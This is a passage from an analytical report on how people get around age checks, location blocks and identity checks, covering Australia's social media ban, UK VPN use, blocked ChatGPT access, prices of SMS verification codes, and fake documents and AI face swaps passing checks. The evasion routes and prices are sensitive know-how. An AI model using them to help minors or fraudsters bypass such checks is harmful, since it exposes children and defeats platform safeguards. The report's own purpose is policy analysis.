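The evidence about what teenagers believe is also mixed. The researchers write that the social environment has barely changed, and 44% of their respondents thought teenagers who complied were less popular, while 5% thought they were more popular. But in the regulator's evaluation, the share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, a larger drop than in actual use. The share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If beliefs like these keep shifting, thresholds measured in April 2026 may not last.

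These thresholds all come from answers to a hypothetical question, and nobody knows how well they predict behaviour. The regulator planned further surveys for June and July 2026, the end of 2026 and late 2027, which should show whether use gradually rises again as the model predicts. The three-month results appear to be the latest it has published. Bursztyn runs a company that makes digital wellness tools and Duckworth advises it, which is relevant because the paper suggests time limits as an alternative to a ban. The company had no role in the research.

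### Services that people use alone

The tipping-point argument applies only to services whose value depends on who else uses them. Pornography mostly lacks that feature, as does a chatbot that a teenager talks to alone.

Suppose a teenager keeps using a service as long as v + s × u is greater than k, where v is what the service is worth to the teenager with no peers on it, u is the share of peers who use it, s is how much their presence matters, and k is the effort of getting around the restriction. On Instagram, s is large. When friends stay, u is high and the teenager stays too, so a small amount of compliance can disappear.

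On a service that people use alone, s is close to zero and the rule reduces to v > k. The same share of people then stop however many of their peers have stopped, so F(x) is a flat line. Compliance settles at that level and changes only when the restriction becomes more of a nuisance or the service less attractive. Moderate friction should therefore have a more lasting effect on this kind of service, and modestly better checks should raise compliance modestly. Brown and colleagues' American data weakly support this, since the fall in time spent on adult sites grew over the eight weeks they observed.

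Peers can also make evasion easier. In the UK, at least half of the children who had got round an age check learned how from friends their own age, according to BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026). If k falls as more friends learn a workaround, some of the feedback returns even when nobody cares who else is on the site. But a workaround spreads because it is useful, whether or not popular teenagers stay on the service. The Australian thresholds don't measure this process, so the two-thirds figure should not carry over to pornography or to most uses of a chatbot.

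### Two British answers about evasion

On 14 July 2026 the UK government published the BMG survey it had commissioned. Of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17, 39% said they had got round an age check at least once, and another 14% had tried and failed. The next day Ofcom published a report concluding that circumvention "appears low". Both findings are defensible because they describe different things.

Ofcom's conclusion rests partly on a survey in which 5% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. The BMG question covered any method of getting past any kind of check, at any time in the child's life. Most of the difference disappears when the comparison is limited to VPNs. In the BMG survey, 10% of children had at some time changed their apparent location to get past an age check, and 7% said they used a VPN to reach age-restricted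 sites, apps or games.

The type of check explains much of the rest. The BMG question counted typed birth dates and tick boxes as age checks, and these are the checks children meet most often. Of the children surveyed, 57% had met a tick box and 56% a request for their birth date, but only 45% had ever met a stronger check, such as a face scan, an ID upload or a payment card. Giving a false birth date was also the most common way of pretending to be older.

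Direct evasion of the stronger checks was much rarer. About 24% of all children had got past a check by posing as somebody else. Of that group, 11% had used a parent's or relative's ID, 5% another person's ID, and 6% an altered image or a disguise. Together, these make up at most about 5% of all children. Adding the 10% who changed their location would bring the total to about 15%. This excludes the 8% who used some other method, which might have worked on either type of check.

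That 15% is a share of all children, but only 45% had ever met a stronger check. As a share of that group, it would be about a third. This estimate is rough, since a child who changes location may never see the check, but it shows that evasion can be rare among children in general and still common among those who meet a stronger check. BMG Research also reports that 60% of children who had got round some check had met a stronger one, though they may not have got round it.

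Some children may have hidden their circumvention in case a parent saw their answers. Parents started the BMG survey, and most then passed the device to their child. About 4% of all children said that they had changed their apparent location to pass a check, although they had not reported ever using a VPN earlier in the survey. The later question stressed that nobody would share their answers, which BMG Research thinks may explain the difference. If so, four of the ten percentage points came from children who had been less forthcoming earlier. Ofcom likewise warns that its 5% may be too low. Boasting could have made the numbers too high, but that seems less likely with a parent nearby.

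The 39% and 5% figures do not include the easiest response to an age check, which is to go somewhere else. When the BMG survey asked about this separately, 37% of children said they had picked a site, app or game because it had no age check, and 34% because its check was easy to get round. Many of these choices were harmless. Games were what children most often wanted from places without checks, and some of those places may have had no reason to check anyone's age.

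### What children do on pornography sites

Ofcom avoided the problem of self-report by putting tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers of a panel of children aged 8 to 14. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 8% of them opened at least one pornography site in a month. Half of these children, 4% of the panel, opened only sites with age checks. Between them, the other half opened 121 sites where pornography was freely available.

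About 65% of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and 87% lasted less than half a minute. The software counted any visit of at least one second, including those in which the child saw only an age check, and it did not record what was on the screen. Children who visited any of these sites opened an average of five of them in a month, which suggests they were looking for one that would let them in.

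Five children who visited pornography sites took part in tracking both before and after the UK's checks began in July 2025. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks that month, fell from 122 to eight, a large drop but in a very small group. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub in the first period but visited 25 different pornography sites in the second. Another went through 15 sites in a single session, moving between them and a search engine for 25 minutes before spending a minute and a half on a page with no check.

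These records support Ofcom's view that age checks work at the sites that have them. But nearly half of the pornography sites that the children visited had no age check, and search engines led children to them. In May 2026, a third of the first-page results for general pornography searches on Google were sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK visitors. Children who wanted pornography apparently found it easier to reach such a site than to get past a face scan.

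However, the study covers only children up to 14 and only their own tracked devices. A 16-year-old is more likely to want pornography and to pass for an adult. Other Ofcom evidence is less encouraging. About one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time in December 2025 on dating services that already had age checks, and Ofcom concludes that the checks had made little difference to older teenagers' use of these services. This points to errors or evasion, but the data don't show which.

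### What stronger checks and enforcement changed

On pornography sites, when the check appeared mattered as well as how strong it was. Some UK sites show a blank page until the visitor passes, while others let visitors browse images and ask for proof of age when they click on a video. Children in the tracking study spent much less time on sites with a blank page. Ofcom recommends that design, because a site that shows anything before the check depends on having correctly separated pornographic images from the rest.

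Dating services have begun adding liveness detection and a challenge age above 18 after the regulator raised the problem, but the report has no figures from after the change. On social media, the share of children who encountered any harmful content did not fall in the months after the UK duties began. These services often rely on age inference, or check only users who try to open particular content, so a child can spend a long time on them without facing a stronger check.

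Enforcement reduced the number of sites with no check. Among the UK's 100 most popular pornography sites, the number with an age check rose from 41 in August 2025 to 64 in June 2026, and ten more blocked UK visitors. Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services added checks or blocked UK visitors. Since January 2026, however, the number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling, as sites without them become more popular and move up the list.

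Some Australian families evidently treated the law as a rule for them, although it binds only the companies. Among parents whose child had lost at least one account, 43.6% said that the platform had closed it, but 36.3% said that the child had and 26.6% that a parent had.

If platforms checked everyone's age, they would remove the most common reason children still have accounts, but some of those children would keep theirs. Some would pass the check by mistake, and others who have never needed a workaround would look for one. The eSafety Commissioner similarly suggests that the current figures show few children using VPNs or their parents' help because few needed to.

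Australia has been slow to test this. In March 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by mid-year. The investigations were still under way at the end of July (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). By then the government had proposed a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence from platforms and the companies that run their age checks (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026).

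In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced plans to take the platforms to court, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). The regulator was still preparing its case (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). The law was also being challenged in Australia's highest court, which held hearings in early November, eleven months after the age limit took effect (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

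## Location blocks and virtual private networks

Some pornography sites have blocked all UK IP addresses instead of checking ages, as Pornhub did in most American states with age-check laws. Ofcom calls this a geoblock and accepts it as an alternative to other safety measures. A VPN gets around a geoblock as easily as it gets around an age check that applies in only one country, and a visitor who gets past the geoblock may find no age check.

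When someone uses a VPN, the website receives the request from the VPN company's server, which passes the page back to the visitor, so better address databases would not help. The block therefore stops only people who don't know how to change their apparent location or don't think it worth the trouble.

### UK VPN use and site traffic after July 2025

VPN use in the UK jumped after age checks became compulsory on 25 July 2025. Ofcom estimated at the time that about 650,000 people a day used VPN apps before the deadline, rising to more than 1.4 million in mid-August and falling to about 900,000 in November, according to the Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* (2025). ISPreview's *Ofcom Monitoring UK VPN Use Due to Circumvention of Online Safety Act* (2025) reports that Ofcom's chief executive put the peak at around 1.5 million.

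Ofcom has since changed its data supplier. The new data put daily users at 1.2 million before the deadline and 2.2 million in the latest figures, extracted in May 2026. That is a lasting increase of a million people by the following spring, compared with about 250,000 by November in the old data. Use may have risen over the winter, but Ofcom says the new data show that use has stayed higher since the initial spike, and it links the drop-off in the old data to the previous supplier.

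Both suppliers estimate VPN use with models because neither can count every user. Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* identifies the first supplier as the analytics firm Apptopia. The second, Similarweb, covers only mobile apps, so its figures leave out VPNs on computers. The jump in VPN use in the summer of 2025 is well established, but the two suppliers' estimates of the lasting increase differ by a factor of four.

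Visits to large adult sites fell over the same weeks. Between July and August 2025, Pornhub lost 31% of its UK visitors, and two other large sites lost 28% and 24%. But Pornhub's 9.8 million visitors in August 2025 were only 13% fewer than its 11.3 million in August 2024. If both comparisons count visitors the same way, about 14.2 million people visited in July 2025, a quarter more than in August 2024. The 31% is the better measure of the decline if the site had grown that much in a year, and the 13% if July was an unusually busy month.

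The broadest count, also from Similarweb, covers about 21,000 adult sites, where estimated daily visitors fell by roughly a third. The count adds up the visitors to each site, so a person who opens five sites in a day is counted five times. If that person proves their age on one site and stops opening the other four, the total falls by four, even if they watch as much as before.

Some of the missing visitors presumably kept watching through VPNs, but the figures don't show how many. Pornhub's audience was 1.5 million smaller than a year earlier, and VPN apps had gained about 750,000 daily users by mid-August. These numbers can't be compared directly, because Pornhub's counts people who visited at least once in a month, while the VPN figure counts people who used an app on a given day. The 750,000 could be the same people every day, or several million people who each used a VPN once or twice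 a week. Many may also have used a VPN for something other than pornography.

Like the American traffic data, these counts can miss VPN users. Similarweb's site count includes people who turn on a VPN at the start of a session but not those who were already connected, and Ofcom accepts that this may explain part of the fall.

Turning on a personal VPN on an Apple mobile device also switches off the tracker that Ofcom used for its panel of 8- to 14-year-olds, according to Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement pornography services report*. The steep fall in those children's recorded visits to Pornhub may therefore be partly due to visits the tracker missed.

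Surveys give a rough idea of what adults did instead. Around a third of UK pornography users said they had used a VPN to avoid a check since July 2025, and nearly half said they had used sites with no check, according to Briefly's *Nearly half of porn users admit to being on adult sites*. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity whose survey Ofcom cites, found that 47% of the adults it asked had cut down on pornography. The same person can do all three, so these figures can't be read as shares of earlier use, as the US panel's can.

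### How much of the increase came from children

According to The Independent, research by Childnet, an online safety charity, found no spike in children using VPNs for the first time after July 2025, although much of the public debate assumes that the new VPN users are teenagers. In an Ofcom survey in October 2025, 4% of parents said their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months.

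The survey by BMG Research allows a rough upper estimate. In May 2026, 26% of children aged 11 to 17 had ever used a VPN, and 34% of those used one every day or almost every day. That is about 9% of children, or roughly 500,000 of the UK's 5.6 million or so children of that age. About 54% of child VPN users had started in the past year. If they were as likely as earlier users to use a VPN almost daily, about 270,000 of the near-daily users had started in the past year.

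The net increase must be smaller than 270,000, because some children start using VPNs every year while others stop or turn 18. Children could account for at most about a quarter of the million extra daily users in Ofcom's new figures, but for all of the 250,000 in the old figures. Who drove the increase therefore depends partly on which supplier's figures are right.

Even frequent VPN users may not be trying to evade restrictions. Among children who had used a VPN, 30% wanted to keep their activity private, 25% wanted to watch videos from other countries, and 22% wanted to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Another 13% had no specific reason or always left it on. Some parents had set up a VPN for every device on the home Wi-Fi. If that VPN connects through another country, a child may never see a UK age check, even without trying to avoid one.

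### Being able to evade and wanting to

Most people who could get round a location block have to decide whether it is worth doing. Research on Chinese internet censorship separates ability from motive better than the UK data do. China blocks many foreign websites, but people there can reach them by routing their traffic through another country.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave a randomly chosen group free access to a tool that bypassed China's internet censorship. Nearly half of the students offered the tool never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites.

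Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to visit blocked news sites by offering small rewards for quizzes whose answers were on those sites. These students kept reading foreign news after the quizzes ended, and their knowledge, political attitudes and plans changed. Their earlier lack of interest therefore came at least partly from not knowing what the sites offered. Little of what they learned spread to other students. Chen and Yang calculate that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained open access.

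In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram, which people already used every day. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) examines Instagram users whose posts carried a location in mainland China, downloads of VPN apps, and new accounts on other blocked sites. Roughly half of the Instagram users kept using it after the block. That is close to the share of Pornhub time that remained in the US panel, although the Pornhub figure is a share of minutes rather than people.

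China's block on Instagram led millions of people to get a VPN, and many of them then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. These new users had not been political, but they began reading banned political pages on Wikipedia and following Chinese activists. The protests at the time probably raised interest in politics anyway, so the block may not explain all of that reading. But the protests alone would not explain why so many Instagram users suddenly needed a VPN.

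Both results make sense if getting a VPN takes much more money, effort and worry than using it. Suppose that getting one takes ten points of money, effort and worry, and that it then opens every blocked site with almost no further trouble. A student values foreign news at two points and Instagram at 12. If the government blocks only the news, the student does not get a VPN. If it blocks Instagram too, the student gets one and can then read the news as well. In Chen and Yang's experiment, getting access took almost no money, effort or worry, but many students also valued the news at close to zero.

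A country that blocks one very popular service may weaken all its other location blocks. The same could happen with age checks. A teenager who gets a VPN for a game can also use it to open a pornography site without proving their age.

In Ofcom's UK survey of people who had looked at pornography online, 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN at some point, compared with 31% of that age group in BMG Research's general UK sample. The surveys recruited people differently, and some of the teenagers will have had a VPN before they had any interest in pornography. Still, people who want restricted material seem much more likely to have the means to reach it, so an average for all teenagers understates how many of those who want it can get around a block.

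### ChatGPT in countries where it was unavailable

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. At first, new users needed both an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country, so a VPN alone was not enough to open an account. China also restricted access itself. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) measures how much scientists in the restricted countries used ChatGPT anyway. Its data end in March 2024, early in the spread of chatbots.

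The method relies on early versions of ChatGPT having overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. The classifier averages the probabilities from four standard methods and labels an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average is above 50%. It was more accurate than two commercial AI detectors, including on a test set with 70 papers whose authors had declared using AI.

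The researchers then applied the classifier to preprints on three servers. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT use in about 12.6% of them, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries. It is unclear from the abstract whether that is a relative difference or a gap in percentage points. If the block had worked, use in those countries would have been close to zero.

Chinese chatbots are unlikely to explain the result. China's first major chatbot became widely available after August 2023, and the gap had already appeared by then. ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot anywhere for the first ten weeks after its launch in November 2022. False alarms are also unlikely to explain the result. The classifier flagged some abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, but at similar rates in both groups of countries.

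Language is a more serious confound. Scientists who write in English as a second language gain more from a tool that polishes English, and none of the restricted countries is predominantly English-speaking, so higher use there may reflect higher demand. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues limited the comparison to Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found higher use in those with restrictions.

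That comparison makes language a less likely explanation, but the countries differ in other ways, such as how much scientists need to publish in English. It also doesn't show how much use there would have been in China without the block, which might have been twice as much. The study is therefore strong evidence that people got around the block, but only weak evidence of what share of use it prevented.

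The classifier also doesn't show who used ChatGPT. A co-author in a permitted country or an editing service could have polished the abstract, and the scientist would have benefited without getting past a location check.

Bao and colleagues conclude that location restrictions have been ineffective in science and possibly in other fields. The extension to other fields is doubtful because scientists have technical skills, foreign contacts and a strong professional reason to write good English. Bao and colleagues themselves cite work on digital piracy suggesting that restrictions may deter casual users more than professionals.

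### Italy's four-week ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Google searches and traffic data showed a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing blocks. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that productivity fell in the short term but people adapted quickly.

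Output could have recovered without programmers getting back into ChatGPT. Other AI tools stayed open, including GitHub's own coding assistant, and programmers could also go back to working as they had four months earlier. A later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), also casts doubt on the 50% figure. Using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, it found that less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code in the short term after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. If many programmers could do without ChatGPT, their output is weak evidence of how many evaded the block.

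Investors seem to have expected the ban to matter. In a 2023 working paper, Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology returned about 9% less during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. That is a large gap for a ban of a few weeks on one chatbot, so investors may have feared a longer ban or further regulation. The result does not measure how many employees used a VPN.

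Both cases date from the first year or so of ChatGPT, and the preprint study would be hard to repeat now. Chinese scientists can use capable domestic models, so an AI-polished abstract from Beijing no longer implies that anyone got past a block. Newer models also tend to use different words and phrases.

More recent evidence comes mainly from what companies detect on their own services. In July 2024 OpenAI extended its blocking because it kept finding API traffic from China, which shows that the restriction was being bypassed by software as well as by people using a chat window. Since then, organised resale of access to Anthropic's Claude models in China has let users reach them without their own VPN. Company detections have the opposite problem to the preprint study, because a company can count the accounts it caught but can't directly count those it missed.

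### Narrowing the leak, and who pays for it

The most direct response is to detect VPNs. A website can buy lists of IP addresses that belong to VPN companies and block visitors who use them or ask those visitors for proof of age. The lists are never complete, because the companies keep adding new addresses. A match also doesn't reveal the visitor's country. To catch UK teenagers this way, a site would have to check the ages of VPN users everywhere, including in countries that don't require age checks.

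Many of the people affected would not be evading anything. The number of daily VPN users before the UK checks was 55% of the present number by Ofcom's new figures, and 72% of the November number by its old ones. Most VPN users therefore probably had another reason for using one, although a long-standing user can also use it to skip an age check.

A company can instead rely on signals that a VPN does not change. These include the country of an app store account, as well as phone numbers and payment cards, which a phone company or bank has to issue. But ChatGPT's early phone-number requirement did not stop scientists in China from using it. The requirement probably discouraged some casual users, but people with a stronger motive could get a number elsewhere.

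A payment card is harder to get than a phone number, but free services usually have no card on file to check. Asking for one would put many people off. In Ofcom's survey of pornography users, eight in ten were uncomfortable with using a credit card to prove their age. Asking puts off far fewer people where they already pay. The Independent reports that one live-video site, which charges for private shows, kept its visitor numbers stable after July 2025. Ofcom suggested that the site's visitors were already used to some friction.

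With device checks, a phone that stores a verified age can send it to a site over a VPN, but the site has to request it. If the site requests it only from visitors with UK IP addresses, a UK user can still avoid the check by using a VPN with a foreign address. The check prevents this only if the site requests the age from every visitor, or if the phone applies the rule based on where its owner lives.

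Checks on account details, such as a bank card, also make different mistakes from checks on an IP address. Suppose an AI company excludes China. An IP address check blocks a British engineer on a two-week trip to Shanghai and admits a Chinese student who lives in London and still uses a Chinese bank card. A card check does the reverse. If the rule concerns where people are, the card check gets both wrong. If it concerns where they live, each check gets one of them wrong. A company that requires both the IP address and the card to match a permitted country refuses both people.

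Travellers already use VPNs to get around location blocks that wrongly exclude them. Among the children in BMG Research's survey who had used a VPN, 17% did so to reach UK content while abroad. A service that refuses all VPN traffic would cut off these users along with the people it means to exclude.

The loss of privacy is harder to avoid, because a card or phone number links a person's name to activity that would be fairly anonymous with only an internet address. Privacy is also one of the main reasons people evade checks. In Ofcom's survey, 96% of the active pornography users who had ways of bypassing age checks had concerns about their personal data. A stricter location check that asks for more personal data would stop some of these users from using a VPN, but it would also give them another reason to choose a site that asks for none.

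## Borrowed, bought and false identities

A phone number or bank card is harder to change than an IP address, but users can often sign up with somebody else's. The account stays tied to the credential checked at sign-up, no matter who logs in later.

Lending, selling and forging are different ways around an identity check. A lender passes the check honestly and then shares the account, usually with someone they know, such as their child. A seller also passes honestly, but sells access to strangers. A forger presents a fake credential or someone else's genuine one.

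Checking credentials more closely helps only against forgery. Lent and sold accounts are usually opened with genuine credentials, so a service that caught every fake passport would still admit their users. To stop these users, the service has to detect that an account has changed hands, check the user again, or limit how many accounts one credential can open.

Accounts that have passed a stronger check than a phone code are also for sale. The gaming platform Roblox told Ofcom that all its users have had to pass a facial age check to use chat since January 2026, and that independent laboratories had certified the technology. Soon afterwards, someone was advertising accounts already verified as belonging to minors for $4.45, according to MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism*. CGMagazine's *Roblox Age-Verification Has Rolled Out, And It Has Problems* mentions eBay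 listings from $4. Adults might buy these accounts to reach children, and more accurate age estimation would not prevent this if a real child took the check. The listings don't show that anyone bought an account or that the accounts worked.

### The price of a phone code

The best price data are for one of the weakest checks, a code sent by text message. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Sellers hold large stocks of SIM cards and virtual numbers, and sell the codes that platforms send to those numbers.

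The researchers found 17 sellers and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. A script collects prices and stock levels from four of them at a time. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the average price is weighted by the number of codes on offer, so it reflects sellers' stock and not necessarily what people buy.

In the year to July 2025, an SMS verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements for buying them. *New index reveals the economics underlying the online manipulation economy* (Beckwith, 2025) reports that prices also tend to be higher where codes are scarce, people are richer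 and there are fewer phones per person. These comparisons between countries can't fully separate the effect of ID rules from the effect of wealth.

SIM cards matter so much because a seller can use each one only once per platform, but on hundreds of platforms. Dek explains that sellers recover the cost of a card on popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, so sales for other platforms are then mostly profit. Fake accounts may therefore be very cheap on platforms where few people want them, even in a country with expensive SIM cards. The index includes OpenAI.

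If an AI company accepts phone numbers from many countries, a buyer can use whichever is cheapest. A company that admits users from the US, the UK and Japan gets no protection from Japan's ID rules, because a buyer can use a British number. Those rules help only where the buyer needs a Japanese number. WhatsApp and Telegram come close to this case, because a user's contacts can see which country the number comes from. Codes for these two apps averaged $1.02 and $0.89, against about $0.10 for X and Instagram. Prices for the WhatsApp and Telegram codes rose by 15% and 12% in the 30 days before national elections, but the researchers found no such link on platforms where a foreign number works just as well.

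Regulation can take one country's phone numbers off the market without ending the trade. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers had suspended verification codes for Russian numbers by September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept offering numbers from other countries. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. The index should show whether British prices rise once the law takes effect.

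A verified account can cost more than a single code, because some codes fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%, largely because platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers. If a buyer pays $0.26 for every attempt, each success costs about $1.24 from the first seller and at most $0.29 from the second. A platform can still block an account that has passed the phone check, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*, and WhatsApp says it also screens users by their behaviour.

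Passing a phone check costs an organisation very little. Anthropic has reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. At the average US price, a verification code for each account would cost about $6,200 altogether.

### When one number opens several accounts

Even these prices can overstate what a bulk buyer pays, because some platforms let one number verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out by how much. Suppose a number costs K and can support m accounts, and each account also costs c for things that nobody can share, such as an email address. A service that assumes one number per account overestimates the buyer's cost by a factor of

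(K + c) ÷ (K/m + c)

for a buyer who fills every number. The factor can't exceed m, and it is close to m when c is small.

Maleki and colleagues applied a version of this to Google accounts, using prices from 2013 and 2014, the only complete set they could find. A single code cost $0.14, and a SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42 and could support at least five accounts. Assuming one number per account overstated the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. With the Cambridge code prices for the US and UK and the old figures for everything else, the factor was 1.2 to 4.3.

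In the same model, with SIM cards at $0.42, an honest user with one account buys a single code, while a bulk buyer registers as many accounts as possible on each SIM card. Raising the price of a code by one cent would cost the honest user a cent and the bulk buyer nothing. A limit of three accounts per number would remove the bulk buyer's saving at no cost to the honest user, although a family that shares a phone might reach the limit.

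### How well document and selfie checks work

A document check requires more than a number. In a typical check on a phone, the user photographs an identity document, the software reads the document's contactless chip if it has one, and the user takes a selfie to be compared with the portrait. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security separately tested commercial systems for the main parts of this process, but did not publish the vendors' names.

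The systems were weakest at judging whether a document was genuine. The department tested them with real driving licences or ID cards from Maryland and California, and with fakes obtained through its own investigators' laboratory. Five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes to meet the department's threshold, and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes. Of the two that met the threshold for fakes, one accepted just under 5.7%.

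Systems that compare the selfie with the portrait did much better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 met the department's thresholds and five met its stricter goals. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the test involved 1,632 volunteers and that the best system wrongly matched two different people in 26 of nearly eight million comparisons. When the impostor resembled the victim in characteristics such as age and sex, the median system made about 11 times as many false matches. An increase of that size would raise a rate of one false match in 10,000 to about one in 900.

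Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 liveness detection systems that need no action from the user let through few enough fakes to meet the threshold, accepting 1.7% of them, and that three of the six systems that ask the user to do something met it.

A document-and-selfie check is strong against someone who finds a lost passport, because the face almost never matches. It is weaker against a false document that carries the user's own photograph, because the face matches and only inspecting the document can reveal the fraud. Reading the document's chip helps, because it carries the issuing state's digital signature, but a service that wants customers with older or simpler documents has to accept some without a chip.

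Companies can make identity checks only so strict before they reject too many genuine users. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports a test, run with the US General Services Administration, in which 3,991 people tried five commercial products on their own phones. Four of the products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of attempts, and the fifth wrongly rejected 53.1%. One of the four rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than others.

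Suppose 10,000 people apply to a service and 100 of them are using fakes. If the check rejects 10.5% of honest applicants and lets through 5.7% of the fakes, it turns away about 1,040 honest people and 94 of those using fakes. Eleven out of every 12 people it rejects are honest. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of fraud, so the company will probably let people try again or appeal, which gives the forgers another chance too.

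### What AI-generated images have changed

A government test may overstate how well websites' age checks work. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) tested the companies that check ages for popular pornography sites in four European countries. Four of the eight companies that accept uploaded identity documents accepted plainly fake ones. The two that also required a matching face did not accept the fakes.

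Ten of the companies also estimate age from a selfie, and each accepted some kind of artificial or recorded face within three attempts. AI face swaps got past eight of the ten, but cruder fakes worked about as well, so most of these checks would be just as easy to bypass without AI.

The American tests concerned fakes presented to a camera. The European researchers also tested fakes sent to the software without passing through a camera, which may partly explain their worse results. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that a European standard for identity proofing now requires independent tests of this second kind of attack as well.

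AI has so far changed the forging of documents less than the faking of faces. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, examined the output of several publicly available image models and found that they imitate a document's general look but miss the printing textures and security features that an expert would check. Vinogradov also suspects that the best-known sellers of forged documents rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing. The study is one specialist's judgement of selected examples, and newer models may do better. More importantly, an upload page that accepts a plainly fake ID doesn't check for those features, so a forgery can pass without them.

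Forgeries were cheap even without much help from AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *US government seizes online marketplaces selling fraudulent identity documents* describes a site that sold images of false documents, covering all 50 states and several foreign countries, for as little as $9. Biometric Update puts the site's revenue at about $1.5 million or more, which would mean roughly 170,000 documents if every one sold at the lowest price.

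### What a working account costs to use

A cheap account can be an expensive way to use a service if the service closes it within an hour, so price and lifetime have to go together:

cost per unit of use = price of a working account ÷ use obtained before it is closed

The price of a working account includes failed attempts. If a $9 forgery passes 5.7% of the time and the buyer needs a new one for each attempt, a working account costs about $158 on average. At a 13.8% pass rate, it costs about $65. The department's fakes were not $9 images, so these figures only illustrate how a better check raises the price of an account even when forgers charge the same.

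Suppose a hypothetical AI service allows 100 free messages a day per account. A bought account costs $2 and lasts ten days, so someone who uses it fully gets 1,000 messages at 0.2 cents each. The company could introduce a stricter check that raises the price of an account to $20, or improve its monitoring so that it closes bought accounts after one day. Either change raises the cost per message tenfold, to two cents, but the effect on a buyer depends on how many messages they want.

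| Buyer | Use wanted | Cost now | Stricter check | Faster detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 20 messages in one evening | $2 | $20 | $2 |
| Determined individual | 50 messages a day for 100 days | $20 | $200 | $200 |
| Organisation | 1 million messages | $2,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

For casual users, only the difficulty of getting an account matters, because they are done using it before the company closes it. The same is true of anyone who needs a single dangerous answer. Faster detection stops these users only if it works within the conversation, which is the job of a content control.

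Either change would cost a determined individual $200 over 100 days, but faster detection would take up more of their time. They would need a new account every day, compared with ten accounts in total under the stricter check. If finding and setting up each account takes half an hour, that is 50 hours instead of five. The time would deter many people more than the $200 would.

An organisation can spread the cost of a stricter check by using each verified identity for several accounts. With five accounts per identity, the check adds far less than the table suggests. At $20 per identity, an account costs $4 and a million messages cost $4,000, while faster detection still costs the organisation $20,000. A limit of one account per identity would bring the cost under the stricter check back to $20,000. Maleki and colleagues mention that sharing also has a drawback for the organisation, because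 a company that can see that five accounts rest on the same identity can close all five when it catches one.

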